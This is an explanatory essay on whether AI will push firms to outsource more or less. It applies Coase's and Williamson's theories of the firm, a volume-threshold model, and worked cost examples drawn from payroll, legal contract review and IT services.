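# Will AI make firms outsource more or less? Theories of the firm and the evidence

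## What is outsourcing, and why do firms make some things and buy others?

Outsourcing means paying another firm or a freelancer to do a task that the buyer's own staff could do. For example, a company with 400 employees has to produce 400 payslips every month, each with the right hours, tax and pension contributions. It can employ a clerk to do this or pay a payroll company that does the same work for many clients. With artificial intelligence (AI) tools, the clerk can do the job in less time. AI vendors (companies that sell access to AI models or tools) can also sell the company a subscription to a product that turns timesheets into payslips with little human work. The payroll company can use AI too, and cut its price. AI can therefore make the task cheaper both to do in-house and to buy, and economists have arguments for expecting either more or less outsourcing.

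Economists call the choice between doing a task and buying it the make-or-buy decision. Firms decide separately for each task, meaning a piece of work whose result one person can hand over and another can check, such as a month's payslips or a reviewed contract. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model the decision for a single recurring category of legal work, and note that a client may take over one category and keep buying the rest. The firm boundary is the line between what a firm does itself and what it buys. A company that drops its payroll supplier and hires a clerk has brought payroll in-house, so its boundary now includes one more task.

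### Outsourcing, offshoring and the AI vendor

Many people confuse outsourcing with offshoring, which means having a task done in another country. Broecke (2024), in *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs*, a working paper from the OECD, separates them by asking who owns the unit that does the work and where that unit is. For an American company's payroll the answers give four cases:

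| | In the United States | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own unit | Its own payroll office (neither) | A payroll centre it owns in Poland (offshoring) |
| Another firm | An American payroll company (outsourcing) | A payroll company in India (both) |

Definitions of outsourcing vary in breadth. The OECD's statistical definition, which UN ESCWA's *Outsourcing* glossary entry reproduces, covers goods and services that a firm buys from outside specialists at arm's length and uses in its own production. Bernhardt, Batt and colleagues (2016), in *Domestic Outsourcing in the United States*, include work that the buyer never did itself and services that suppliers sold under contract from the start, but they see little point in studying office supplies, which firms have always bought. Asking whether the buyer could do the task with its own staff leads to much the same definition. A start-up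 that has always used a payroll company is outsourcing, even though no job ever left it. Outsourcing can therefore grow across an economy without any firm closing a department.

AI vendors make it harder to distinguish outsourcing from in-house work. A vendor whose product delivers finished payslips is an outside supplier of the task, just as the payroll company is. A clerk who uses an AI model to check timesheets is doing the task in-house with a bought tool, much as an earlier clerk used a spreadsheet. Even then, the firm depends on an outside supplier. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) argues that a firm that writes its own software with AI still owns the code and directs the work, but rents the models, computing power and development tools from outside providers and pays by use. Such development falls between in-house production and a market purchase.

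### Coase's question and his rule

The standard account of why firms do anything themselves comes from the economist Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*. Economists of his day described an economy directed by prices, in which workers move to whatever use of their labour pays better. Coase noticed that inside a firm, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager gives the order. He asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), he recalled another form of the puzzle. Many Western economists held that Lenin could not run Russia as one big factory, yet managers planned the work in some very large factories in the West.

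Coase's answer was that using a market has costs. The buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, draw up a contract, inspect the work and settle disputes. Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, a post on an economics blog, illustrates how large these transaction costs once were with an example presented only as a story. A factory in 1937 wants another firm to pay its workers. Someone has to look up contractors in the phone book, ask around about their reputations and meet their representatives at the plant to go through the hours. Walking down the hall to the factory's own payroll office is far easier. By 2007, the factory could find and deal with a contractor online.

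Coase gave a further reason, which applies to services more than to goods. A buyer who wants a long contract cannot say in advance exactly what it will need. An employment contract avoids this problem by setting only the limits within which the employee will follow instructions, so the employer can decide the details later. For example, a manager can tell a payroll clerk to leave the payslips and answer a letter from the tax office, whereas a payroll company might reasonably ask for an extra fee to do this.

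Organising work inside a firm saves these transaction costs, but according to Coase, no single firm does everything, mainly because managing has costs too. These internal coordination costs rise as the firm takes on more, because managers have more to direct, the tasks become less alike and farther apart, and people and equipment more often end up in the wrong place. Coase compares the two kinds of cost to get his marginal rule, that a firm grows until organising one more transaction itself costs as much as carrying it out through the market, or as much as another firm would spend organising it.

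Some invented numbers show the rule at work. A company needs ten office tasks, and each costs the same to perform wherever it happens. Organising the first task inside the company takes $2,000 a year of managers' time, the second $4,000, the third $6,000 and so on, up to $20,000 for the tenth. Buying any one of them costs $9,500 a year in searching, negotiating and checking. The company does four tasks itself, because the fourth costs $8,000 to organise and the fifth would cost $10,000, and it buys the other six. Now suppose that a new technology halves one cost or the other:

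| What the technology halves | Tasks done in-house | Tasks bought |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 6 |
| Transaction costs only | 2 | 8 |
| Internal coordination costs only | 9 | 1 |
| Both | 4 | 6 |

In 1937, Coase listed the telephone among the changes that tend to make firms larger, since it helps managers direct work at a distance. In a footnote on the same page, he added that most inventions change both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of using the market, and that if the telephone reduced the cost of using the market more, it would make firms smaller. The same is true of AI, and we cannot tell from the theory alone which cost it will reduce more.

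The example is simplified. In practice, one side can usually do the work more cheaply than the other, and a firm needs enough of the work each year to justify the fixed cost of doing it in-house (the volume threshold). Transaction costs also vary between purchases, and Oliver Williamson, who developed Coase's theory, described the conditions that make them high.

### Why AI is expected to cut the cost of office work

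*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) compared people and models on a task close to payroll. The company Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, with an average of five and a half years of experience, for four exercises in closing a company's books at the end of the month. They had to find the right figures in the company's files, do the sums and deliver a table. Their average score was about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took less than ten minutes each time. For each scoring criterion met, the model cost $0.21 and the accountants $10.35, or 49 times as much. Part of that gap comes from the accountants' low scores, but if they had met every criterion in the same hours, they would still have cost roughly $3.80 for each, about 18 times as much as the model. The accountants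 also lacked much of what they normally rely on, such as colleagues to ask and familiarity with the company, and the exercises did not test dealing with clients.

AI does worse on less clearly defined work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models the regular work of their research organisation, Epoch AI, and marked the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The two best models met 65% of those standards on average. Every output would have been sent back for revision had it come from an employee, so a person still had to find and fix the faults. One basic chart-making task did reach the standard, and Epoch now partly automates it. The best model scored 12% on *GDPx*, a benchmark that Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built from frontier-level work in fields such as chip design, finance and law. AI has thus cut costs most where the instructions are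 clear and the result is easy to check, as with payroll. On open-ended work, the cost of corrections reduces the saving.

AI also changes the balance between fixed and per-use costs. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, describes a future AI that surpasses people in most fields and turns scarce, expensive talent into an input with a high fixed cost and a very low cost for each further use. Today's models already partly fit this pattern. The vendor pays to build the model, and a company with forty contracts a year can use it without employing a lawyer.

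### Three measures of outsourcing

Researchers can measure outsourcing by the share of spending that goes to outside suppliers, by the quantity of work that firms buy, or by which firms employ the people who do the work. The payroll example shows that these measures can give different results. Suppose the company buys 4,800 payslips a year at $10 each, for a total of $48,000, and spends another $432,000 on in-house office work. It would save $24,000 a year if the payroll provider adopted AI and halved its price, or if the company brought payroll in-house and paid $15,000 for a quarter of a clerk's time and $9,000 for an AI tool.

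| | At the start | Supplier halves its price | Company brings payroll in-house with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to outside firms | $48,000 | $24,000 | $9,000 |
| Share of office spending | 10% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| Payslips bought | 4,800 | 4,800 | 0 |
| Who employs the payroll clerk | The supplier | The supplier | The company |

When the supplier halves its price, the share of spending that goes to outside firms falls by almost half, even though the company buys as many payslips as before. A researcher who sees only the spending figures could easily mistake the price cut for a move in-house. Bringing payroll in-house would not reduce the share to zero, because the company would then pay an AI vendor.

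Employment figures can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an industry has 100 payroll clerks working for suppliers and 100 working for the companies themselves. If AI lets the suppliers do the same work with 50 clerks, their share of clerks falls from a half to a third, even though no payroll work has moved in-house.

Bernhardt and colleagues cite a calculation that domestic providers of outsourced services in the United States, excluding telecommunications and finance, accounted for 7% of GDP in 1982 and 12% in 2006. Because these figures are in dollars, they don't separate more work from higher prices. Bernhardt and colleagues also report that professional and business services, an industry that sells mainly to other firms, grew from 7.3% of payroll jobs in 1970 to 13.9%. They call this measure crude because households buy some of those services and contract workers are also found in every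 other industry.

Measures of outsourcing can disagree, as they did recently in legal services. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the largest American law firms grew by 13% in 2025, while the hours they billed hardly changed. The share of privately employed lawyers who work outside the legal-services industry, most of them for client companies, was 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. Neither the hours nor the jobs show that clients were relying on these firms much more, although revenue alone would suggest it.

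### Where work goes when it leaves a supplier

A supplier that loses work to AI has not necessarily lost it to its client's own staff. The work can go to any of four places:

- The client's own staff may take it over, usually with AI tools. Only in this case does the firm boundary move to take in the task.
- An AI vendor may take it over. The client still buys the task from outside, but fewer people work on it, and the employment figures for the old supplier's industry fall.
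- A cheaper supplier may win it, at home or abroad, perhaps because AI has made its work good enough. Zhang and colleagues stress this possibility for law, where lower-priced firms saw stronger growth in demand than the largest ones. The client's boundary stays where it was.
- Nobody may do it. A company that used to pay for a monthly market report may find that it can manage without one.

Some of the in-house work that AI adds was not previously done by a supplier. Zhang and colleagues model a person with a legal claim who can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the matter. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 30% of the time and spends the equivalent of $3,000 in effort on drafting. Going alone is then best for claims worth between $10,000 and about $23,300. If AI halves the drafting effort, the range widens to between $5,000 and about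 $28,300. People with the added claims above $23,300 would otherwise have hired a lawyer, but those with claims below $10,000 would have given up, so their filing takes no work from lawyers. Similarly, a company that starts checking every minor contract with an AI model, having never sent such contracts to a law firm, does more work in-house without taking any from a supplier.

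## If AI cuts the cost of a task, when does the work move inside the firm and when outside?

Whether a firm should do a task itself depends partly on how often it needs the task. A company that signs ten supplier contracts a year will usually send them to an outside lawyer, while a company that signs a thousand can keep its own lawyer busy. Zhang and colleagues model this choice and show how AI can move a task into the firm or out of it.

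### The volume threshold

The model covers one recurring category of work, such as reviewing supplier contracts, and uses four quantities:

- F is the fixed cost of being able to do the work in-house for a year, whatever the volume. It pays for keeping up the necessary knowledge, supervising the work and coordinating it with the rest of the firm.
- c is the in-house cost of each contract, mostly the reviewer's time.
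- p is the price that an outside lawyer charges for each contract.
- q is the number of contracts that the company has each year.

Doing the work in-house costs F + qc a year, and buying it costs qp. Each contract that the company reviews itself saves it p − c, so it should do the work in-house once these savings add up to at least F. That happens when

q ≥ F / (p − c)

The right-hand side is the volume threshold. Suppose that F is $60,000, c is $200 and p is $500. Each in-house review then saves $300, so the company needs 200 contracts a year to recover the fixed cost. With 100 contracts it would pay $80,000 in-house and $50,000 outside. With 300 it would pay $120,000 in-house and $150,000 outside. If p is no higher than c, in-house reviews save nothing that could recover the fixed cost, and the company buys at any volume.

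Zhang and colleagues note that a company's existing lawyers may be able to take on extra work. In that case, a category of legal work can move in-house without new hires, and employment statistics will not show the move.

### Why the effect of AI is ambiguous

AI can lower c by speeding up each review, F by supplying knowledge that the company once had to hire, and p if the outside lawyer uses it too. To see the combined effect, Zhang and colleagues differentiate the threshold with respect to technological progress. If T stands for progress and a prime marks how fast each cost changes as T rises, the threshold changes at the rate

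[F′(p − c) − F(p′ − c′)] / (p − c)²

The denominator is a square, so it is positive and the sign depends on the numerator. When F falls, F′ is negative and the first term lowers the threshold. The second term raises the threshold if the outside price p falls by more dollars than the in-house unit cost c, because each in-house review then saves less, and lowers it if c falls by more.

The threshold falls if F drops by a larger percentage than the gap p − c, and rises if F drops by a smaller one. In the example, a 10% cut in all three costs lowers F to $54,000 and the gap to $270, so the threshold stays at 200. A difference of a few percentage points in the outside lawyer's price cut can determine whether the threshold falls or rises. If the other two costs still fall by 10%, a 7% cut in the lawyer's price lowers the threshold to about 189, and a 13% cut raises it to about 212.

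### Transaction costs and a worked example

In the model, p stands for the whole cost of an outside solution. The following extension, which Zhang and colleagues do not make, separates out the transaction costs, such as the time spent briefing the lawyer and checking the advice, as an amount t for each contract bought. Each bought review now costs p + t, and the threshold becomes

q ≥ F / (p + t − c)

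In *Routine Work, Firm Boundaries, and the Rise of Local Supplier Entry* (2026), a buyer similarly outsources a bundle of tasks only if doing them internally would cost more than the supplier's price plus an "interface cost", which depends partly on how structured the buyer's work is.

If t is $100, the threshold in the example is 60,000 / (500 + 100 − 200), or 150 contracts. The table shows the threshold after AI halves different combinations of the four costs, and what companies with 130 and 200 contracts a year would choose.

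| What halves | Calculation | Threshold | 130 contracts | 200 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 / (500 + 100 − 200) | 150 | Buys | In-house |
| F, c, p and t | 30,000 / (250 + 50 − 100) | 150 | Buys | In-house |
| F and c | 30,000 / (500 + 100 − 100) | 60 | In-house | In-house |
| p | 60,000 / (250 + 100 − 200) | 400 | Buys | Buys |
| F, c and p | 30,000 / (250 + 100 − 100) | 120 | In-house | In-house |
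| c and p | 60,000 / (250 + 100 − 100) | 240 | Buys | Buys |
| t | 60,000 / (500 + 50 − 200) | about 171 | Buys | In-house |

When all four costs halve, each company pays half as much and neither changes how it gets the work done. Whether work moves inside or outside the firm depends on which cost falls most, not simply on the task becoming cheaper.

Two rows are less obvious. When F, c and p halve and t does not, work moves in-house even though AI has cut the client's and the supplier's costs by the same percentage. Transaction costs are still $100 per review, but a bought review now costs $350 instead of $600, so they make up a larger share of it. When c and p halve and F does not, the percentage savings on each contract are again equal, but work moves outside. Each in-house review now saves $250 instead of $400, so the company needs more of them to recover the same $60,000.

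The formula also gives the outside price that would keep the threshold at 150. If F and c halve while t stays at $100, the outside lawyer has to charge $200. That is a 60% cut, compared with a 50% fall in the company's own costs.

### How far in-house costs really fall

Halving c takes more than a cheap AI model. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), the cost of having AI do a task is the price of the computing it uses, including failed attempts, plus the wages of people who review and correct the output until it is acceptable. A producer uses AI only if this total is no higher than the cost of having a person do the task. Suppose a review used to take the company's lawyer two hours at $100 an hour. With AI it takes $10 of computing and 54 minutes of checking, so c falls from $200 to $100. If computing then becomes ten times cheaper, c falls only to $91, because the lawyer's time still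 costs $90. The computing bill may also fall less than the price of computing, because *The Headless Firm* (2026) points out that models use more computation on each task to check and refine their reasoning as the price falls.

AI can raise F. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* lists new costs for companies that write their own software with AI, including oversight of AI-written code, quality checks designed for it, and connecting the result to existing systems. Much of this is a fixed cost. In the contract example, if AI halves c but raises F from $60,000 to $75,000, the threshold stays at 150. Any larger increase in F would push work outside.

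The same paper argues that software vendors also use AI to cut their costs, so the shift towards in-house development will vary by application. It expects a strong shift for simple applications, a modest one for moderately complex systems, and hardly any for the critical systems in which companies keep their main records. These judgements come from an analysis of the factors in the decision, without measured costs, but they fit the model. AI saves most on simple applications, where buying previously had the clearest cost advantage.

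### Cheaper tasks raise the quantity

So far q has stayed the same. But firms tend to want more of a task when it becomes cheaper, and the extra volume can push a firm past an unchanged threshold.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) gives a rough estimate of how much use rises when cost falls. In its data on customers' requests to Claude models through Anthropic's programming interface, tasks that cost 1% more were 0.29% less frequent than otherwise similar tasks, which implies that a 10% cut in cost would raise use by only about 3%. The report calls this analysis preliminary, and use by all of a model's customers may respond differently from the number of contracts that one company reviews. If the same relationship held for contracts, halving the cost would raise the number by about 22%, so a company with 125 contracts would then have 153. In the row of the table where all four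 costs halve, this company would cross the threshold of 150 and bring the work in-house.

The response could be much larger for software. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total use. Programs for a single user, or for a need that lasts a few weeks, were once too expensive to write and may now be worthwhile. The paper does not settle whether total demand for software will rise by more than its cost falls. A firm could reach the volume threshold without such a large response, since any increase in q brings it closer.

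The quantity effect can still be too weak to matter. If only the outside price halves, the cost of a bought review falls from $600 to $350, and on the same assumption a company with 140 contracts would want about 164 reviewed. That is still below the threshold, which has risen to 400.

Moving in-house also raises the quantity, because once a firm has paid F, each further unit costs less than buying it. At the original costs, a company with 140 contracts, ten short of the threshold, would pay $84,000 a year to buy the reviews and $88,000 to do them in-house. Suppose it also has 40 minor contracts, each worth $350 to review. It leaves them unread when a review costs $600, but at an in-house cost of $200 it would gain $150 on each, or $6,000 in total. That outweighs the $4,000 difference, so the company should move in-house slightly below the threshold.

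### Do suppliers pass on their savings?

A supplier whose costs fall does not have to lower its price by the same amount. Pass-through is the share of a cost change that reaches the price. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz 2019) sets out the textbook case, in which demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and each unit costs the same to produce. A monopolist then passes on half of any cost change, and the share approaches 100% as the number of competitors grows.

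In this case, a monopolist's most profitable price lies halfway between its unit cost and the highest price that any client would pay. If no client would pay more than $700 for a review and each review costs the lawyer $300, the most profitable price is $500. When AI halves the lawyer's cost to $150, that price falls to $425, so a 50% fall in cost lowers the price by only 15%. Four equal competitors would pass on 80% of a cost saving, so the same $150 saving would lower the price by $120. If only one of the four adopts AI, the price falls by $30, which is one reason to expect outside prices to lag behind costs early on.

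The next table assumes that AI has also halved the client's F and c, and that t is still $100.

| What happens to the supplier's $150 saving | Price | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier keeps all of it | $500 | 60 |
| A monopolist passes on half | $425 | about 71 |
| Four competitors pass on 80% | $380 | about 79 |
| Suppliers pass on all of it | $350 | about 86 |

All four thresholds are far below the original 150. Even full pass-through does not halve the price, because the lawyer's unit cost was only $300 of the $500. The other $200 covered overheads and profit, which AI has not reduced in this example.

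Ritz shows that more competition does not always increase pass-through. If each extra unit costs a supplier much more than the last, competitive markets can pass on less of a cost saving than a monopoly would. A supplier already working at full capacity may pass on nothing, since it cannot take more work at a lower price. A law firm whose few senior specialists are fully booked is close to this case.

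Clients can push prices down if they can do the work in-house. The threshold implies that a client with q contracts will pay at most F/q + c − t per contract. For a company with 100 contracts, that maximum is $700 at the original costs and $300 once F and c have halved. A lawyer who charges $500 must now cut the price to $300 or lose this client, and still earns $150 on each contract if AI has halved the lawyer's own cost. If the lawyer makes the cut, the work stays outside the firm and the client pays 40% less.

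Clients of IT service companies appear to be using this kind of pressure. The chief executive of Persistent Systems said that clients want the same work for 25% to 30% less (Ishwarbharath B, Abhirami G and Suresh, 2026, *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts*, Reuters). Under a contract that Cognizant signed with Daimler Truck in February 2026, the two companies split the savings from AI, according to people familiar with the terms. The chief executive of Tech Mahindra said that rivals were guaranteeing prices on the assumption of productivity gains of 70% to 80% over five to seven years, a risk his company had declined to take. Infosys has walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense. In the contract-review example, if F and c have halved, a price cut of 25% to 30% would put the threshold between 80 and 86, so many clients would still have reason to leave.

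Existing contracts also delay price cuts. According to Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, AI is changing IT service delivery faster than contracts expire, and clients are revisiting the terms before renewal. A long fixed-price contract lets the supplier keep its savings until the next negotiation, but it also keeps the client from moving the work in-house. The price and the choice to move the work in-house then come up together.

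Evidence from legal services is mixed. In a survey of 657 in-house legal professionals in 30 countries by the Association of Corporate Counsel (2025) and the legal software company Everlaw, nearly 60% had seen no noticeable savings from their law firms' use of AI. Asked why, 63% cited the early stage of adoption and 58% said that law firms had not adjusted their prices. But 59% did not know whether their law firms used AI on their matters, so many would have had difficulty judging whether it saved them money.

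A year later, only 8% of the 300 American professionals in Everlaw's next survey reported no savings (Pasternak 2026, *New Research*). Savings were significant for 13%, moderate for 56% and slight for 23%. The difference between the surveys is weak evidence of a trend, because they drew on different groups and Everlaw sells AI tools to legal departments. Pasternak attributes the savings partly to work that clients now do themselves, so the figures do not measure law firms' price cuts alone.

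Billing by the hour makes it harder to see how much of AI's savings reach clients. In Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*, two officials of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright say the firm bills only for hours worked, so clients benefit when AI saves time. The same article cites Wells Fargo data showing that large American firms raised their rates by more than 10% in a year. After a 10% rate increase, the bill for a one-hour review falls only if AI saves more than about five and a half minutes. Zhang and colleagues describe conditions under which a premium law firm charges more as it loses work.

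### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, an in-house review and a specialist's review are the same product. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* accounts for part of the difference in quality, because its costs of correction include the time needed to bring AI output up to an acceptable standard, but it leaves out the value of work that is better than acceptable. If a specialist's review were worth $500 more to the company than its own, the saving in the row where F and c halve would disappear, and the company would buy at any volume.

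The model also leaves out the cost of errors that nobody catches. *The Headless Firm* defines the cost of a task done by an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps with little supervision) as computing plus the expected cost of mistakes. It argues that for actions such as signing contracts or filing documents with regulators, the expected cost of mistakes is far larger than the cost of computing and does not shrink as computing gets cheaper. Suppose that the company's staff, working with AI, miss a clause that costs $50,000 in one contract out of 200, and a specialist misses one in 500. The expected loss is $250 for each in-house review and $100 for each review by the specialist. Including these losses raises the threshold from 60 to about 86. If the specialist also agrees to pay for its mistakes, the advantage of buying is larger.

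The formula also leaves out ownership. A company that reviews its own contracts builds up a record of which terms it has accepted and from whom. If an outside lawyer does the review, the lawyer may keep much of that knowledge. A company that outsources may also come to depend on a supplier, which can later demand terms more favorable to itself. For software, *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* lists cost as only one of seven factors in choosing whether to buy or build.

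Finally, the model takes the outside price as given, although suppliers enter and leave the market. If AI makes it cheap to set up a small contract-review firm, competition from new firms will lower p and raise the threshold. If existing suppliers lose clients, however, p can rise and the threshold can fall. Suppose a supplier has fixed costs of $200,000 a year and a unit cost of $300, and reviews 1,000 contracts a year at $500 each, which just covers its costs. AI then halves its clients' F and c but not its own costs. The threshold falls to 60, and the supplier loses half of its contracts as clients take the work in-house. To cover its costs on the other 500, it would have to charge $700. At that price the threshold falls to about 43, and more clients leave.

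## Does AI make it cheaper to buy from outsiders?

In the contract-review example, halving the $100 transaction cost of buying each review raised the volume threshold from 150 contracts a year to about 171, so lower transaction costs favour buying. How far AI can cut these costs depends on why they are high for some purchases and tiny for others. Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, offered an explanation.

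### Williamson's conditions

Williamson started from two assumptions about people. Bounded rationality means that people try to act sensibly but cannot foresee every event or take in every relevant fact, so any long contract has gaps. Opportunism means that some people will mislead a partner or exploit a gap when they gain from it, and that nobody can reliably identify them beforehand. Contracts cause trouble only because both assumptions hold. A buyer and a supplier with perfect foresight could write down what happens in every case, and if both always acted in good faith, a promise to be fair would cover whatever the contract left out.

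Most purchases still go smoothly, because a dissatisfied buyer can find another supplier. Williamson named three features of a transaction that favour doing the work in-house:

- Asset specificity is the extent to which an investment loses its value outside one relationship. Suppose a payroll company spends $30,000 on learning a factory's unusual shift rules and connecting its software to the factory's time clocks. No other client has a use for this work, and the factory would have to pay for it again if it changed supplier. Either side can then press the other for better terms, which economists call hold-up.
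- Uncertainty is the chance that circumstances will change in ways that the contract does not cover. If the factory alters its shifts every few months, each change can open a new negotiation with the payroll company, which an employer avoids.
- Frequency is how often the transaction recurs. Only recurring work repays the cost of a department, which is the idea behind the volume threshold.

Asset specificity matters most. Without it, a buyer can respond to changed circumstances by switching suppliers, so it can keep buying from outsiders even when its purchases are frequent and unpredictable. When specificity is high and the purchase is rare, as with a new factory building, Williamson expected the parties to use a market contract and let an outside expert such as an architect settle disputes. He expected firms to do work themselves when it is specific, uncertain and frequent.

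AI could weaken some of these conditions and strengthen others. Software that reads and drafts long contracts eases bounded rationality. If AI writes the code that connects a supplier to a client's systems, the $30,000 investment might fall to $5,000, which would make it easier for both sides to leave. But AI doesn't give anyone a reason to be more honest, and a supplier that keeps changing its models adds uncertainty.

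### Search, contracting, monitoring and enforcement

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do most of the work of using a market at very low marginal cost. They expect large shifts in what firms make and buy once agents do this well. They focus mainly on consumers and do not predict whether firms will outsource more or less, but they expect the cost of buying to fall, so their argument favours more outsourcing.

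AI can most easily cut the cost of searching for suppliers, because an agent can request and compare many quotes at once. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to spread first in markets with many possible partners who take effort to judge, such as freelance hiring, business procurement and legal services. However, sellers can use agents too. Shahidi and colleagues describe employers who are swamped with job applications because a tailored cover letter now takes almost no effort to write. Suppose a tender that used to draw eight bids now draws 200, and a manager needs 15 minutes for each. Screening then takes 50 hours instead of two, unless AI does the screening too. They suggest that platforms may have to charge for posts to restore the signal that effort used to give. Sellers may also find better ways to hide their true prices. Many economists expected the internet to make sellers charge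 the same price for the same product, but this largely did not happen.

AI agents change contracting because the only cost of an agent's time is computing. According to Shahidi and colleagues, an agent can start negotiating earlier than a person would, continue for longer and hold many negotiations at once. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) applies this to procurement, where a large firm has many suppliers too small to be worth a buyer's time. Agents could bargain with all of them, but any systematic mistake would recur in every deal.

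AI agents could also write contracts that cover many more events, so buyers would have less need for an in-house department to handle surprises. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, considers a carmaker that needs a part whose design may change over time. The agent has to know what the rest of the company is trying to do, but some employees gain by withholding that information, such as workers who hide how much time the new part would save. Managers whose careers depend on the choice will try to influence the agent. And if the agent produces a 20,000-page contract, somebody has to sign it and accept liability for terms that no person could read and understand. In Williamson's terms, AI relaxes bounded rationality during drafting, but bounded rationality is a constraint again when a person has to sign. Bryan expects the benefits of agents to lag their technical ability, perhaps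 by many years, because companies and laws have to change first.

AI reduces the cost of monitoring a supplier most when rules determine the correct result. A company that buys 4,800 payslips a year might check one in twenty by hand, which takes 20 hours at five minutes each. An AI agent can recalculate all of them from the timesheets. Checking whether a lawyer's advice on a disputed clause was sound is much harder for an AI agent, because it requires the same judgement as giving the advice.

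Enforcement is the furthest from being solved. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that digital identities, verified credentials and reputation records could together make it safe to negotiate even over small purchases. Some of the parts exist. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) lists technical standards that let an agent reach an outside service (the Model Context Protocol, or MCP), pay for it (x402), and look up another agent's identity and past conduct (ERC-8004). The paper finds no standard that decides who gets a service when many agents want it. None of the three listed standards makes a supplier fix bad work, either.

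### Coordinating many suppliers

A company that outsources many tasks also has to make its suppliers' work fit together. For example, its payroll company needs data from the time-clock vendor and sends figures to the pension administrator and the accountant. *The Headless Firm* argues that AI changes how the cost of this coordination grows with the number of suppliers.

The argument starts with links, the connections between two systems that somebody has to build and maintain. Connecting n suppliers directly to one another takes n(n − 1)/2 links, while connecting each of them once to a shared standard takes n.

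| Suppliers | Links if every pair connects | Links through a shared standard | New links for one more supplier (pairs / standard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 / 1 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 10 / 1 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 50 | 50 / 1 |

Earlier software standards were also meant to make buying from outsiders cheaper, but they often failed because their data formats were rigid and connections broke whenever one system changed. *The Headless Firm* predicts that AI will do better, because a language model can translate between formats that do not match exactly and rewrite a connection when it breaks.

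The saving is lost if checking the combined work becomes too expensive. In the paper's model, checking a task that involves k suppliers costs

b·k^γ + d·s·k²

The first term covers checks that apply to each supplier separately. The exponent γ is below 1 if the buyer can reuse the same tests for many suppliers. The second term covers results that have to agree with each other, and s is the share of suppliers this applies to. This term grows with the square of k because each pair has to be compared. If b and d are 1 and γ is 0.5, going from 4 suppliers to 16 raises the checking cost from 2 to 4 when s is 0. When s is 0.1, the cost rises about eightfold, from 3.6 to 29.6.

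The paper therefore predicts that firms will split work among many outside suppliers in research, analysis and content production, where people can review results and reverse mistakes. It does not predict this for core financial ledgers or for settling payments, where every record has to match. A business that needs its payroll, tax and pension figures to agree to the cent falls between these cases.

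The evidence so far is thin. *The Headless Firm* reports that connecting a new tool through MCP often takes a roughly constant amount of a developer's time, but it calls its evidence anecdotal and leaves measurement to later work. Tassilo Klein and Sebastian Wieczorek, who wrote the paper, also founded a company that builds infrastructure for AI agents in businesses. The comparison with pairwise links probably also overstates the gain for many buyers, because a company that collects each supplier's work itself and passes it on already has one connection per supplier.

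A shared standard does not guarantee an open market either. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, point out that a standard specifies how to call a supplier's service, while the AI system that assembles the work decides which supplier to call. Its owner can rank suppliers, replace them with its own product, or take a larger share once they have tailored their services to it. The last of these is another case of asset specificity, between the supplier and the AI platform. Shahidi and colleagues see a similar risk for buyers, since a marketplace's own agent may steer them towards what suits the marketplace.

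### Coordination inside the firm gets cheaper too

AI can also take over monitoring, reporting and passing information between departments. By Coase's rule, lower transaction costs move work outside the firm only if internal costs fall by less.

Suppose that $20,000 of the $60,000 fixed cost of in-house contract review pays for coordination, such as managers' time and reports to other departments. Suppose also that AI halves the transaction cost of a bought review from $100 to $50, which saves a company with 150 contracts $7,500 a year. If internal coordination also becomes $7,500 cheaper, or 37.5%, the threshold above which in-house review is cheaper stays at 150 contracts. If the coordination cost halves instead, the fixed cost falls to $50,000 and the threshold to about 143, so slightly more companies should do the work themselves even though transaction costs have also halved.

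*The Headless Firm* accepts that AI would allow larger firms if it passed on information accurately. It cites Williamson's 1967 model, in which instructions and reports lose some accuracy at each level of management, so that a firm with many levels loses control. The paper still expects the cost of buying from outsiders to fall more in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as law and medicine, mainly because a supplier can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. It expects firms to grow in stable fields such as logistics.

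Bryan's carmaker suggests that internal costs will not fall easily either. Some of them come from employees with conflicting interests, and an AI agent that reports faster does not remove the conflict. Nobody has yet measured how much both kinds of cost fall in the same firms.

### Fake suppliers and the price of trust

French firms that gained broadband internet bought more from outside suppliers, but Noahpinion warns against assuming that AI will have the same effect. A buyer can use AI to research a payroll company, but a fraudster can also use it to invent one, with a fake website, clients and reviews, then take a client's money and disappear. The post cites a BBC report on foreign sellers who used AI-generated images and false histories to pose as family-run British businesses. The victims were shoppers, and companies buying services usually check more carefully, but checking is itself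 a transaction cost that rises as fakes become more convincing.

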